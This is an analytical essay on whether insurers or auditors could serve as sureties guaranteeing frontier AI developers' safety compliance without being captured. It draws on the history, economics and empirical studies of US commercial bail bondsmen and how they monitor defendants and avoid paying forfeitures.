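# Sureties for frontier AI developers: whether insurers or auditors can guarantee compliance without capture

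## What a surety does and who would play the part in AI

A surety is a person or company that promises to pay, or to perform, if someone else fails in a duty. Bail bondsmen are a common example in American criminal courts. Suppose a court sets bail at $10,000 for a defendant who does not have the money. The defendant pays a bondsman a non-refundable $1,000, and the bondsman promises the court $10,000 if the defendant does not appear for trial. The court releases the defendant, and the bondsman now has a reason to make sure that the defendant comes back.

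Some proposals for governing AI would use a similar guarantor for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer would have to take certain precautions, and an insurer or licensed auditor would guarantee that it did. A guarantor with its own money at risk might watch more closely than a thinly staffed public agency. It might also end up serving the developer that pays it, a problem known as capture.

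The North Carolina Department of Insurance, in *Surety Bonds*, lists the three standard parties to a bond: the principal, who owes the duty; the obligee, whom the bond protects; and the surety, who answers to the obligee if the principal fails. In the bail example, the defendant is the principal, the court is the obligee and the bondsman is the surety. The bond is the written promise to pay the $10,000, and forfeiture is the court's order that the money is due.

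There is usually a fourth party, an insurance company that guarantees the bondsman's bonds. Almost every state requires bondsmen to contract with one so that courts know they can pay (Gordon, 2021, *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation*). The insurer usually takes a tenth of the premium, which is $100 for guaranteeing the whole of the $10,000 bond. Insurers can also shape the terms of release. Gordon recounts the complaint of Ronald Egana, a Louisiana defendant with bail of $26,000, whose bondsman refused to remove an ankle monitor, saying the insurer would not allow it.

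### Surety, insurer and auditor

Surety bonds and insurance policies are different contracts, though people often confuse them because insurance companies sell both. BusinessMirror's *The difference between a surety bond and an insurance policy* (2021) explains that an insurance policy binds two parties, the insurer and the insured, while a surety bond involves three: the principal, the obligee and the surety. The principal must repay the surety for any loss, and signs an agreement to do so before the obligee receives the bond. According to HUB International, an insurance broker, pricing also differs, because an insurer expects losses and bases its premium on how likely they are, while a surety expects none and charges a premium that is closer to a fee for lending its credit.

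If a builder with a performance bond walks off the site, the surety gets the job finished and bills the builder. By contrast, if a builder with liability insurance drops a beam on a passer-by, the insurer pays the passer-by and the builder owes nothing beyond any deductible. Shifting the loss to the insurer creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the cost. Insurers try to limit this with deductibles, exclusions, inspections and higher premiums for careless clients.

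An auditor examines the principal's records or systems and gives an opinion on them. If the principal later causes harm, the auditor usually pays nothing unless someone can show that the audit was negligent or dishonest. An auditor may still be an excellent monitor, but because it has not promised to cover the loss, its incentive to monitor well has to come from its licence, its reputation or its exposure to lawsuits over its own work.

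A surety's right to recover from the principal is called recourse, and for a long time courts were reluctant to grant it to people who stood bail in criminal cases. In *United States v. Ryder* (1884), three sureties had paid the government on a $10,000 bond for Edward Williams, who had absconded, and wanted to recover the money from his property. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a surety who pays an ordinary debt takes over the creditor's rights against the debtor, but it refused to extend the rule to criminal bail. Paying the bond did not discharge Williams's duty to appear, and if the government helped the sureties collect from him, it would "relieve them from the motives to exert themselves" in bringing him to court. The opinion also repeated an English judge's worry that a surety with a promise of repayment leaves the public with one person's security where it had asked for two.

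The 1884 ruling concerned sureties who had no express promise of repayment, but in *Leary v. United States* (1912) the U.S. Supreme Court considered one who did. The surety on a $40,000 bond had signed on the understanding that the defendant's railroad stock would serve as security. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found no fault with this arrangement. He reasoned that the interest in producing a defendant had become "impersonal and wholly pecuniary", and that it made no difference to the government who ultimately bore the loss. Bondsmen now routinely ask for collateral and for relatives' signatures on the bond, as Helland and Tabarrok (2004) describe in *The Fugitive*.

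Holmes was right that the government receives the same $40,000 whoever bears the loss, but his 1912 opinion is much weaker as an account of who has a reason to watch the defendant. A bondsman who holds $10,000 of good collateral against a $10,000 bond loses nothing when the defendant runs. But someone else does, perhaps the defendant's mother, who has pledged her house and may keep a better watch than any bondsman. Recourse therefore shifts the incentive to watch rather than destroying it, so long as the people who ultimately bear the loss can pay. When they are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court would award, recourse is worth little, and the surety keeps both the risk and the reason to watch.

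### From kin to commerce

The oldest English sureties were relatives, neighbours and lords. *The History of Bail and Pretrial Release* (Schnacke, Jones and Brooker, 2010) traces the practice to Anglo-Saxon law, under which most wrongs were private matters that an offender settled by paying the victim a sum called the bot. Because prisons were expensive, the accused went free once a surety pledged that he would appear and that the victim would receive the bot. The pledge equalled the penalty, so if the accused fled, the surety paid the accuser and the matter was over. *Freedom comes at a Price* (Butler, 2021) instead describes the sum as the accused's wergeld (the price the law set on a person's life) plus restitution, but in both accounts everyone knew what the surety owed and why.

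The surety also had power over the accused. Butler notes that a surety was known in law as a "living prison", and that judges under Edward III reportedly thought it acceptable for a surety to lock up the accused.

After the Norman Conquest of 1066, royal courts took over from private settlement, and physical punishment replaced money for all but the least serious offences. This left no clear way to match a surety's pledge to the penalty, and Schnacke and colleagues call any sum set against a punishment such as hanging largely arbitrary. A person who might lose a hand or a life also had more reason to run than one who owed a fine. Trials came later because judges travelled a circuit, and many of the accused waited in primitive jails. Butler gives the example of a surety fined 40 shillings in 1165 for a man who failed to turn up, when 50 shillings would have bought a warhorse. Sureties who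 could not find the money often paid in instalments for years, and they risked outlawry or prison themselves.

The commercial bail trade began much later, in America. Most state constitutions gave defendants a right to bail outside capital cases, but on the frontier many defendants had no friends or family nearby to vouch for them and plenty of empty country to disappear into. A stranger with money could stand surety instead. Historians usually credit Peter and Thomas McDonough of San Francisco with the first true bail business. The brothers began by writing bonds as favours to lawyers who drank in their father's bar, and started charging when they learned that the lawyers were charging clients for the bonds. By 1898 the saloon had become a bonding firm.

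According to Gordon, only the United States and the Philippines have a legal trade in bail, and in Canada and England a contract to pay another person's bail is a crime. Four American states (Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin) have also abolished the business. Sawyer, writing for the Prison Policy Initiative, finds commercial agents at work in more than 40 states. Gordon cites federal figures showing that, among felony defendants whom courts released in large urban counties, the share who used a commercial bond rose from 24% in 1990 to 49% in 2009.

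### Filling the roles for frontier AI

Bail is simple because it involves one defendant, one court, a date and a sum. In a similar arrangement for AI, a frontier developer would take the defendant's place, but there is no agreement on who or what would fill most of the other parts.

| Role | In bail | For frontier AI | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The defendant | The company that trains the model | Mostly; firms that modify or deploy it might also count |
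| Obligee | The court | A government, or the people a model injures | No |
| Duty | To appear on a set date | To follow stated safety practices, to avoid certain harms, or both | No |
| Breach | An empty chair in the courtroom | A broken rule, or a harm that someone traces to the model | No |
| Sum | The bail amount | A fixed penalty, or damages with no known ceiling | No |
| Guarantor | The bondsman, with an insurer behind | An insurer, an auditor or a licensed verifier | No |

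The choice of obligee influences several of the other choices. If the developer owes its duty to a government, a legislature could set a penalty in advance, much as a judge sets bail, and the guarantor would owe that sum for a broken rule even if nobody was harmed. If the developer owes its duty to injured people, the guarantor's promise looks more like liability insurance, with nothing payable until someone is hurt and the amount depending on how badly. The first kind of guarantor therefore has a reason to care about compliance itself, whereas a dangerous practice costs the second kind nothing until it leads to a claim.

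Breach is also much harder to see. A court clerk knows by the end of the morning whether a defendant has appeared, but a developer might skip a safety test or weaken a safeguard inside its own systems without anyone outside the company noticing for months. Someone therefore has to check for breaches, and needs access to do so.

Setting the size of the bond raises the medieval difficulty again. An Anglo-Saxon pledge could match the penalty because the penalty was money. The gravest harms people fear from frontier AI are tail risks, meaning very unlikely but extremely damaging events, and there is no agreed price for those. Some would exceed the combined assets of the developer and its guarantor. A smaller bond could still be useful, because it only has to be large enough to change behaviour. A $10,000 bail bond, for example, isn't an estimate of the harm to society if the defendant flees.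 But whoever sets the bond needs some idea of how much the developer gains by cutting corners, which is also hard to estimate.

A bail bondsman can often repair a breach after it happens. The law lets the bondsman go after a missing defendant and bring them back, and if that happens quickly enough, the court may cancel or refund the forfeiture (remission). An insurer cannot bring back a stolen model or undo an attack that a model has helped carry out, so it would have to act beforehand. It could inspect, demand changes, or withdraw cover only as far as the contract or the law allowed.

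The proposals differ in the last row. Some would have developers buy liability insurance and rely on the insurer to police them. Others prefer an independent verification organization, a private body that a government would license to certify developers against safety outcomes. State legislators have already put versions of that idea into bills. Such a verifier is closer to an auditor than to a surety, unless the law also makes it pay when a developer it certified causes harm.

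### Three ways for a guarantor to fail

Critics of private guarantors tend to use "capture" for everything that might go wrong, but the term then covers at least three different problems that need different remedies.

Capture, in the strict sense, means that the guarantor serves the party it is supposed to check. For example, an auditor might find a serious problem and know what it ought to say, but write a gentler report because the client can hire someone else next year. The natural remedies concern who appoints, pays and can dismiss the guarantor.

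Even an entirely independent guarantor may under-monitor, because monitoring can cost it more than it saves. Suppose that regular calls and visits to the defendant cost the bondsman $200 and cut the chance of flight by five percentage points. If the bondsman stands to lose the full $10,000, the visits save $500 on average and are worth making. If the bondsman holds a car worth $7,000 as collateral, only $3,000 is at stake, the average saving falls to $150, and there is no financial reason to make the visits. The incentive to monitor depends on net exposure, meaning what the guarantor expects to lose after recourse, remission, the limits of its policy and its own possible bankruptcy. An AI insurer with a policy limit of $100 million loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger. Correcting this would require increasing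 the guarantor's net exposure, since greater independence would not change its incentive.

In the remaining case, the guarantors weaken the authority that is supposed to collect from them. Schnacke and colleagues quote a 1941 *Time* article on an early example in San Francisco, which credited the McDonoughs' firm with bringing the underworld and the police department together in an "inevitably corrupt amalgam". Gordon argues that the modern trade exerts its influence through legislatures. Nine companies control the thirty surety corporations that underwrite most of the roughly $14 billion in bail bonds written each year, and Gordon says this concentration helps them fund trade associations and lobbying that block reform. The account is partisan, since Gordon wants surety companies out of the market and relies on campaigners' figures, but the incentive it describes is real enough, because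 these companies owe money when courts enforce forfeitures strictly.

Raising what a guarantor stands to lose may not fix under-monitoring, because it gives the guarantor a stronger reason both to watch the principal and to fight the rules under which it pays. Which it does will depend on which costs less. A bondsman who can get a forfeiture cancelled with a phone call has less need to visit the defendant, and an insurer that can narrow its policy or lobby for a cap on damages has less need to inspect a developer.

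People who want insurers to act as sureties for frontier developers are betting that the insurers' incentive to monitor will outweigh any competing incentive. Those who favour licensed auditors think that independence and professional duty can achieve much of the same result without financial liability, and those who favour public supervision doubt that a private firm will monitor developers properly with or without it. They disagree about whether financial liability makes a third party an honest monitor, a question that the bail trade has been testing for more than a century.

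## Evidence that bail bondsmen monitor defendants

Defenders of commercial bail first argue that the public alternative works badly. In the large American counties that Helland and Tabarrok studied, about a quarter of released felony defendants missed a court date, and about 30% of those were still missing a year later. The police were responsible for finding them but had little time to do it. Baltimore had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants in 1999. California's corrections department estimated the state's backlog at more than 2.5 million, including over 2,600 for homicide. A bondsman who will lose $10,000 unless a particular defendant returns has a much stronger reason to search for him.

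### What a bondsman does

A bondsman's work starts before release, when they decide whether to accept the defendant as a client. They can refuse anyone, and Clipper, Morris and Russell-Kaplan (2017) note in *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism* that the trade has no standard procedure for deciding. A defendant whom every bondsman refuses usually stays in jail, unless they can pay the court directly.

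According to Helland and Tabarrok, a typical bail bond application form covers the defendant's address, present and former employers, spouse, spouse's employer, parents, children's names and schools, union membership, previous arrests, and car, including the number plate and the lender. Some of this helps the bondsman judge the risk, but much of it is for finding the defendant if they disappear. One bondsman explained that the first three digits of a social security number showed which state had issued it. This could reveal that an applicant had lied about where they were born, and suggest where they might have family.

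Bondsmen also generally want more than one co-signer, and may take a lien on a co-signer's house or car. Relatives who co-sign then have their own reason to watch the defendant, and can drive the defendant to court.

Some bondsmen require clients to check in periodically after release. They also remind clients of their court dates, and remind a client's mother too if she has co-signed. In Texas, a bondsman whose client stops answering the phone can file an "affidavit to go off bond". If the court accepts it, it issues a warrant before the hearing, which gives the bondsman a chance to return the client to jail in time.

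If the defendant misses court, the bondsman typically has 90 to 180 days to recover them before the money is due, though Dallas County allows 180 days for misdemeanours and 270 for felonies. Clipper and colleagues report that bondsmen there first try to settle the matter through the co-signers, and that bounty hunters are a relatively rare last resort. Helland and Tabarrok likewise say that bondsmen mostly chase their own clients and call in a specialist when someone seems to have crossed a state line.

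The pursuers have broader legal powers than the police. They can break into the defendant's home without a warrant, use the force needed to make the arrest, hold the defendant temporarily, and bring them back from another state without extradition proceedings.

### The incentive to monitor

All of this costs money, so how much of it will a bondsman do? Let *m* be the amount of monitoring, *c(m)* its cost, and *p(m)* the chance that the defendant fails to return, which falls as monitoring rises. Let *L* be the bondsman's net exposure. The bondsman wants to keep the total expected cost, *c(m)* + *p(m)L*, as low as possible, and therefore adds monitoring until

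−*p′(m)L* = *c′(m)*.

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more monitoring. The left-hand side is the expected saving, which is the drop in the chance of failure multiplied by the loss, *L*. The minus sign is there because *p′* is negative. If monitoring has diminishing returns, a smaller *L* means that the bondsman monitors less.

Suppose an unwatched defendant has a 20% chance of disappearing, and roughly every $70 spent on monitoring halves that chance. The chance is then *p(m)* = 0.2*e*^(−*m*/100), where *m* is monitoring spending in dollars. The bond's face value is $10,000 throughout.

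| Net exposure | Monitoring worth paying for | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $300 | 1% |
| $3,000 | $179 | 3.3% |
| $1,000 | $69 | 10% |
| $500 | $0 | 20% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern matters for any guarantor. Monitoring stops before the guarantor's exposure reaches zero. A bondsman who still stands to lose $500 does no monitoring, because the first dollar spent on it would reduce his expected loss by no more than a dollar. A court looking only at the bond's face value would see no difference between the top and bottom rows. In practice, *L* may be small because families have pledged enough to cover the bond or because courts rarely collect. An AI insurer's net exposure would depend on different factors.

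A bondsman can lose much of their income if only a few defendants disappear. A hundred bonds of $10,000 bring in $100,000 in premiums at the usual 10%, but make the bondsman liable for up to $1 million. If five defendants are never found and the bondsman recovers nothing from anyone, the forfeitures cost $50,000. The remaining $50,000 has to cover the insurer's share, the office, the staff and the searches. Ten such failures would use up all the premiums.

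Bondsmen say that 95% of their clients must show up in court for them to break even. That is plausible on these figures if running costs take about half of the premiums, but only if "show up" includes clients who miss a court date and return later. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, 17% of defendants released through bondsmen missed at least one court date, and paying $10,000 for each of them would have ruined the firm in the example. But about four-fifths of those who missed court were back within a year, leaving three or four of the original hundred at large. The bondsman's profit therefore depends heavily on getting people back before the recovery period ends.

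### Felony defendants in large counties

Helland and Tabarrok tested whether this incentive changed what defendants did. They used federal data on felony cases from 1988 to 1996, a sample of one month's filings from about 40 jurisdictions chosen to represent the 75 most populous counties. They compared four kinds of release. A defendant released on their own recognizance only promises to return. A defendant with a deposit bond leaves up to 10% of the bail with the court and owes the rest after a failure to appear, while a defendant with a cash bond leaves the full amount. Courts return deposits and cash, sometimes less a fee, to defendants who appear. A defendant with a surety bond pays a bondsman a fee, which the bondsman keeps whether or not the defendant appears.

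The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Release | Missed court | Of those, still at large after a year | At large per 100 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 26% | 32% | about 8 |
| Deposit bond | 21% | 33% | about 7 |
| Cash bond | 20% | 40% | about 8 |
| Surety bond | 17% | 21% | 3 to 4 |

These raw figures overstate or understate the bondsman's effect by an unknown amount, because judges do not assign types of release at random. Selection can matter a great deal. When overcrowded jails had to release defendants under court order, so that neither a judge nor a bondsman had picked them, 45% missed court.

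To deal with this, the two economists matched defendants on propensity scores, which estimate the probability that someone with given characteristics would receive a given kind of release. They calculated the scores from the charge, previous felony arrests, earlier missed court dates, whether the defendant was already on probation or parole, age, sex, the local police's clearance rate, the county and the year. They then paired defendants whose scores were almost identical but whose releases differed. If two defendants were equally likely to leave jail through a bondsman and only one did, the bondsman may have caused any difference in their behaviour, provided that nothing missing from the data explains it.

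Among matched defendants, those with a bondsman were 7.3 percentage points less likely to miss court than those released on their own recognizance, a reduction of 28%, and 3.9 points less likely than those on deposit bonds. They missed court 1.7 points more often than those on cash bonds, but that difference was not significant.

The effect on fugitives was larger. Among matched defendants who had missed court, the share still at large a year later was 17 percentage points lower for those released through a bondsman than for those released on their own recognizance, 15.5 points lower than for those on a deposit bond and 25.6 points lower than for those on a cash bond. The gap opened within a week of the missed court date. Helland and Tabarrok concluded that bounty hunters were considerably better than the police at bringing people back.

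The 25.6 points call for caution because comparing only people who missed court exaggerates the bondsman's advantage over cash and probably understates it over own recognizance. Someone who has left $10,000 with a court and still fails to appear has probably decided to lose the money and stay hidden, as Helland and Tabarrok suggest. Those who miss court after release on their own recognizance include many more who forgot or fell ill and were never hard to find. The last column of the table avoids this problem, although it doesn't use matching, and it also shows that bondsmen's clients were at large about half as often as everyone else.

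### Whether screening explains the results

The more serious worry is that bondsmen choose their clients. Their application form collects details about jobs, relatives and property that the federal data lack, so matching cannot adjust for them. If bondsmen turn away the people most likely to flee, their clients will flee less often than others with the same charge and record, even if the bondsmen never monitor them.

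As one of several checks, Helland and Tabarrok compared arrests for new crimes. A bondsman doesn't usually forfeit the bond when a client is rearrested, so they reasoned that rearrest rates would reveal unrecorded differences in risk. Defendants released through bondsmen were rearrested at about the same rate as matched defendants released on their own recognizance or on deposit bonds, and at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than those on cash bonds. The comparison with cash bonds may therefore understate how well bondsmen perform, because their clients appear somewhat riskier.

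They also matched bondsmen's clients with defendants in states that ban commercial bail. The clients were 7.8 percentage points less likely to miss court than defendants released on their own recognizance in those states, and 6.2 points less likely than those on deposit bonds. Judges in those states couldn't send anyone to a bondsman, so that selection didn't affect the comparison group, but bondsmen had still approved every one of their clients.

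One test used defendants who were arrested twice and released on their own recognizance after the first arrest. After the second, some were released through a bondsman and others on their own recognizance again. If bondsmen hunt for clients who flee, a defendant with a bondsman in the second case should also be easier to find for the first. Of the defendants with a bondsman in the second case, 1.49% became fugitives in the first, compared with 8.04% of those with no bondsman in either. The difference was statistically significant, but the group with a bondsman had only 134 members, so 1.49% is two people. Bondsmen had also screened each of them before signing, so the group may have been less likely to flee in the first place.

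So screening probably explains some of the effect on appearance, though it is hard to say how much. It is a weaker explanation for recapture, where the bondsman has a large financial stake and unusual powers. The difference between screening and monitoring matters for AI because a bondsman can choose from thousands of defendants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. A guarantor could refuse one of them, but it would have to contribute mostly by monitoring the ones it accepted.

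The rearrest figures also hint that a guarantor will watch only for the event that costs it money. They showed no sign that bondsmen, who lose money when clients miss court, reduced crime by those clients. This is weak confirmation, because Helland and Tabarrok assumed there would be no such effect when they designed the check. Morris (2013), in *Pretrial Release Mechanisms in Dallas County, Texas*, likewise found mostly no difference in new offences between kinds of release. A guarantor of an AI developer's safety tests might be just as indifferent to dangers that the tests did not cover.

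### What the cash result implies

Defendants who post cash bail get their money back if they appear in court. Nobody holds a lien on a relative's house, and no bounty hunter will pursue them if they fail to appear. Yet they appeared about as reliably as bondsmen's clients. The money at stake may therefore matter more than the presence of a third party for getting people to court in the first place.

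One can read this in the bondsman's favour. Most people with a bondsman could not have posted the full sum themselves, and co-signers and collateral may give them about as strong a reason to appear as someone with savings has. Because the bondsman can claim against the collateral and co-signers, a client stands to lose more than the fee. That would answer Justice William O. Douglas's 1971 argument that commercial bail gave defendants no incentive to comply because they never recovered the fee.

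Unlike most criminal defendants, a frontier developer may have a great deal of money. If defendants comply because they have money at stake, a government could hold the developer's own cash and would not need a guarantor. A guarantor would be useful mainly for doing what a deposit cannot, as bondsmen do when they pursue defendants who have already fled.

### Money bail without bondsmen

Later studies of bail reform isolate the effect of money better, mostly in places where bondsmen play little or no part. APPR's *Financial Conditions of Release* (2024), a research summary for American courts, distinguishes secured bail, where someone must put up money, property or a bondsman's bond before release, from unsecured bail, where the defendant pays nothing unless they fail to appear.

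Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, studied Philadelphia, where a new district attorney stopped requesting money bail for 25 kinds of lesser offence in February 2018. Magistrates could still set it, but the share of eligible defendants released on their own recognizance rose by 11 percentage points. The share in jail hardly changed, because most of those who benefited would have got out anyway by paying $500 or less, agreeing to supervision or accepting unsecured bail. The reform therefore removed the financial incentive without releasing many more people. They compared the change among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones over the same months, so they did not have to guess why a particular person got a particular type of release.

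Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable rise in missed court dates after Philadelphia's bail reform. For offences where the reform cut money bail but left supervision unchanged, they could rule out an increase of more than one or two percentage points from eliminating money bail. They point out that missing court is already a crime, and that many defendants miss it through disorganisation or poverty rather than by choice. But the study tested only small sums, and bondsmen are uncommon in Philadelphia because defendants can pay the court a 10% deposit. They note that places giving up bondsmen may need somebody else to keep defendants informed about court dates.

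A study of Kentucky found a different result for money bail, but it isn't evidence about sureties because the state outlawed commercial bail bonds in 1976. Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in automatic release on own recognizance for low-risk people arrested for certain minor offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) made the same kind of before-and-after comparison between eligible and ineligible defendants, across 99 counties. Own-recognizance release rose by about 50 percentage points, far more than in Philadelphia, and missed court dates rose by 3.3 points from a base of 10.7%.

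Before the reform, some Kentucky counties relied on money bail and others on unsecured bail, which let Albright estimate the effect of removing each. Abolishing the up-front payment raised the rate of missed court dates by about 12 percentage points among defendants who no longer had to pay, while abolishing unsecured bail had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Some of the increase came from releasing people who would otherwise have been in jail and unable to miss court. But Albright calculates that these people would have had to miss court more than 70% of the time to account for the whole increase, so the up-front payment probably did deter some defendants from missing court.

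Defendants seem to have responded to money they had already handed over and largely ignored money they might owe later. This helps explain why bondsmen insist on collateral. It also raises the question of how strongly bondsmen are motivated by their own promise to pay, since they typically deposit no cash with the court, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *All profit, no risk*.

It is less clear which missed court dates money bail prevents. Researchers have begun to separate people who deliberately stay away from those with transport or childcare problems, as APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* notes. In *Financial pretrial release and innovations in outcome measurement*, Terranova and Slepicka (2025) used the court's reaction as a rough guide to the difference in a sample of 1,776 released defendants. To address selection, they weighted the sample so that the people they compared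 had similar recorded characteristics. Financial release cut missed dates that drew no formal response by 16 points but had no effect on those that did, which they take to be wilful. If they are right, money bail works more as a reminder than as a deterrent. However, they tested financial release as a category and did not isolate the bondsman's contribution.

The Bail Project's *The False Promise of Bail* (2025), a study of one American city, found no association between money bail, in cash or through a bond, and better court attendance. The Bail Project campaigns against cash bail. The lack of an association is also weaker evidence than either reform provides, because judges may demand money from the defendants they trust least.

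Monitoring can also work without financial liability. Ouss and Stevenson cite research by Fishbane and colleagues in which a clearer court summons cut missed court dates by 13% and text messages cut them by 21%. These reductions are close to the 28% that Helland and Tabarrok found for bondsmen, although the defendants were different. Clipper and colleagues describe an experiment by Austin, Krisberg and Litsky (1985), who randomly assigned supervised release to defendants unable to get out before trial. About 86% returned for every hearing. A public agency that phones defendants may therefore achieve much of what a bondsman does before a defendant goes missing.

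### Bondsmen, lawyers and cash in Dallas

Direct tests of bondsmen are rarer. *Release Mechanism and Pretrial Failure in Large Urban Counties* (Stolzenberg and D'Alessio, June 2026) revisited surety and deposit bonds. Clipper and colleagues ran the fullest test in a single place, using the records of everyone booked into the Dallas County jail in 2008. Studying one county avoids a weakness in Helland and Tabarrok's data, where the same kind of release could mean different things in different courts. Bondsmen also accounted for most releases in Dallas County, 14,705 of 22,019 in Morris's earlier report on the 2008 bookings.

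Clipper and colleagues again matched defendants on propensity scores, using a richer list of characteristics that included poverty, marital status, mental illness and days spent in jail. Bondsmen's clients missed court less often than everyone else. The difference was 10 percentage points compared with cash bonds, 12 to 15 points compared with release through the county's pretrial services office, and 12 points compared with bonds posted by the defendant's lawyer. Among felony defendants, the advantage over cash was 15 to 17 points. This contradicts Helland and Tabarrok's finding that cash did as well as a bondsman, and it is the best evidence that bondsmen improve appearance rates beyond the effect of the money at stake.

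The reliability of the Dallas comparison depends partly on how missed court dates were counted. For most releases, a date counted as missed when the court issued the order that begins forfeiture, and judges had wide discretion over when to do so. One judge might issue it after the first absence and another only after several. If judges were slower to act against a bondsman they dealt with every week, some of the gap would reflect leniency rather than attendance. The study had to use a different marker for pretrial services releases because the county rarely moved to forfeit those bonds. The pretrial services office also had only a handful of staff in 2008, so the comparison shows little about how a well-run public agency would perform.

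Screening is a problem here too. Clipper and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded trait would need to shift the odds by more than 40% to overturn their most fragile result, and by more than that to overturn most of the others. But having a relative willing to pledge a house could be such a trait, because it would make a bondsman more willing to sign and the defendant more likely to appear.

Texas lets lawyers act as sureties for a fee similar to a bondsman's, and the lawyer owes the county the full bond if the client does not appear. If this liability were enough to make lawyers watchful, we would expect their clients to miss court less often than people with no surety, but they missed it about as often. Morris counted only 684 releases with a lawyer as surety, though, and according to Clipper and colleagues, only commercial bondsmen use co-signers. Lawyers may also be reluctant to send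 someone after a client they earn money defending, or they may not have expected to have to pay.

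## How bail sureties avoid paying

A bondsman's promise to a court creates a reason to watch the defendant only if the bondsman expects to pay when the defendant disappears. Critics of commercial bail argue that bondsmen and their insurers almost never pay. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, about 18% of felony defendants on surety bonds miss a court date. A hundred defendants with $10,000 bonds might pay a total of $100,000 in premiums. If the bondsman had to pay the full bond for each of the 18 who missed court, he would owe $180,000, almost twice the premiums.

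Reporters at *Mother Jones* examined the accounts of 32 insurers that back bail bonds and found losses of less than 1%. Insurers that write surety bonds for other industries lose about 13% on average. Car and property insurers typically pay out 40% to 60% of their revenue, according to Gordon.

Part of this gap exists because the 1% counts only insurers' losses, and an insurer pays only when the bondsman cannot. Most defendants who miss a court date also come back, and the law usually then excuses the bondsman from paying. The dispute is over how much of the money still owed after that was never paid to the courts.

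Most of the people who have compiled evidence on this want commercial bail to end. The Prison Policy Initiative campaigns against money bail, and the 13% figure comes from a report by two other campaigning groups, Color of Change and the ACLU. Much of their raw material is more neutral, because it comes from auditors, court committees and local newspapers. Sawyer (2022) compiled a table of these reports and counted 28 states where somebody had found serious problems with forfeitures. Some of those problems were found decades ago, and the count doesn't show how often bondsmen avoid paying.

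### Who bears the loss when a bondsman pays

A bondsman can limit losses by choosing clients whose families have money. One New York agent turned away defendants whose families could not cover the loss if the defendant disappeared, and reported a single default in two years. By this standard, a defendant who might flee but whose parents own a house is a better client than a poor defendant who would certainly have come to court.

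Bondsmen generally ask for collateral worth the full bond. An Arizona bondsman told a reporter that when a court forfeits bail, the loss falls on "Mom and Dad", who have put up their home or vehicle. The court still gets its money in such a case.

Besides taking its tenth of the premium, the insurer usually requires the bondsman to put another tenth into a "build-up fund", which the bondsman cannot withdraw. If a defendant disappears for good, the bondsman pays first. If the bondsman cannot pay, the money comes out of the fund, and the insurer uses its own money only once the fund is empty. Gordon reports that AIA Bail Bond Surety, which has existed for more than a century and underwrites about $700 million in bonds a year, has never paid a forfeiture.

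An insurer in this position could report almost no losses even if courts collected every forfeiture in full, as long as its bondsmen stayed solvent. So although the 1% figure is good evidence that insurers bear little risk, it does little to show that courts go unpaid. Establishing that requires evidence of what happens after a defendant misses court and how much money courts receive.

### Waiting for the defendant to come back

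Laws in 38 states give the bondsman a grace period after a defendant misses a court date, and in ten of them it lasts at least six months. Courts often extend it. Many defendants come back on their own during the grace period, and police pick up others at traffic stops, since the court has usually issued a warrant. A North Carolina prosecutor complained that the bondsman "sits back and waits" for the sheriff to do the work.

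In Salt Lake County, Utah, 928 defendants on surety bonds missed court in 2015. Bondsmen brought back 13% of them and law enforcement brought back the rest. Critics also cite a figure from Jefferson County, Colorado, that is nearly useless because most people who enter a jail were never a bondsman's clients. It shows that bondsmen delivered fewer than 0.5% of all the people booked into the jail.

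The Salt Lake figure is compatible with Helland and Tabarrok's finding that bondsmen are better than the police at recovering fugitives. If the police would have missed the 13 in every hundred whom Salt Lake's bondsmen brought back, those 13 would account for most of a gap like the 17 points in that study. The police can do most of the recovering while bondsmen still bring back some people the police would have missed. However, the bondsmen avoid paying for all hundred, not just the 13 they brought back.

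Public agencies may also monitor defendants for the bondsman before any go missing. In eight of ten large Colorado counties with professional pretrial services, courts regularly ordered defendants to post a financial bond, usually a commercial one, and to report to the public agency. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies says this makes the agency "a kind of guarantor for the bail bondsman". The association represents these agencies, but its description is fair, because the state requires a guarantee and then pays for supervision that reduces the guarantor's risk.

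### Contesting forfeitures and getting them back

A bondsman whose client is still missing can try to have the forfeiture cancelled. In Utah, the court clerk had 30 days to send notice of the missed court date by certified mail to both the bondsman and the insurer, with the prosecutor's contact details, and to put the surety's details on the arrest warrant. If the clerk got any of this wrong, the surety owed nothing. In North Carolina, a bondsman could file a motion to set the forfeiture aside. The motion succeeded automatically unless the district attorney or another interested party objected within 20 days, even if the bondsman had given no reason. San Francisco's bondsmen challenged about five forfeitures a month and won an estimated three-quarters of those challenges without opposition. An insurer's agent in Oklahoma said the company's payments were low because "we're more aggressive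 with our attorneys."

Courts have a respectable reason for leniency in the old principle that nobody should lose everything for failing to do something on time. California's courts read the forfeiture statutes in the surety's favour, and one said its main aim was to protect the people who had pledged their property to the surety. If a judge makes an insurance company pay in full, the company may recover the money by taking the home of a defendant's relative. Recourse can therefore weaken enforcement as well as monitoring.

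A bondsman who has already paid may get the money back through remission. According to the Florida House staff analysis *Bail Bonds* (2026), bondsmen in the state have 60 days to pay a forfeiture. If the defendant later returns or is caught, and the delay has not spoiled the prosecution, the court must refund a share that falls with time: all of it within 90 days of the forfeiture, 95% within 180 days, 90% within 270 days, 85% within a year, and 50% within two years. To qualify, the bondsman must have caught the defendant, contributed substantially to the capture, or paid the cost of bringing the defendant back.

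The scale gives the bondsman a reason to keep searching after paying, and to search quickly, which is the main argument for remission. But the last way of qualifying lets a bondsman who did no searching recover most of a bond by paying only for transport. Auditors who examined five Florida counties also found that courts did not always enforce the rules. Of 25 sampled cases in which the bondsman had missed the payment deadline and should have lost the right to a refund, courts granted one in 23.

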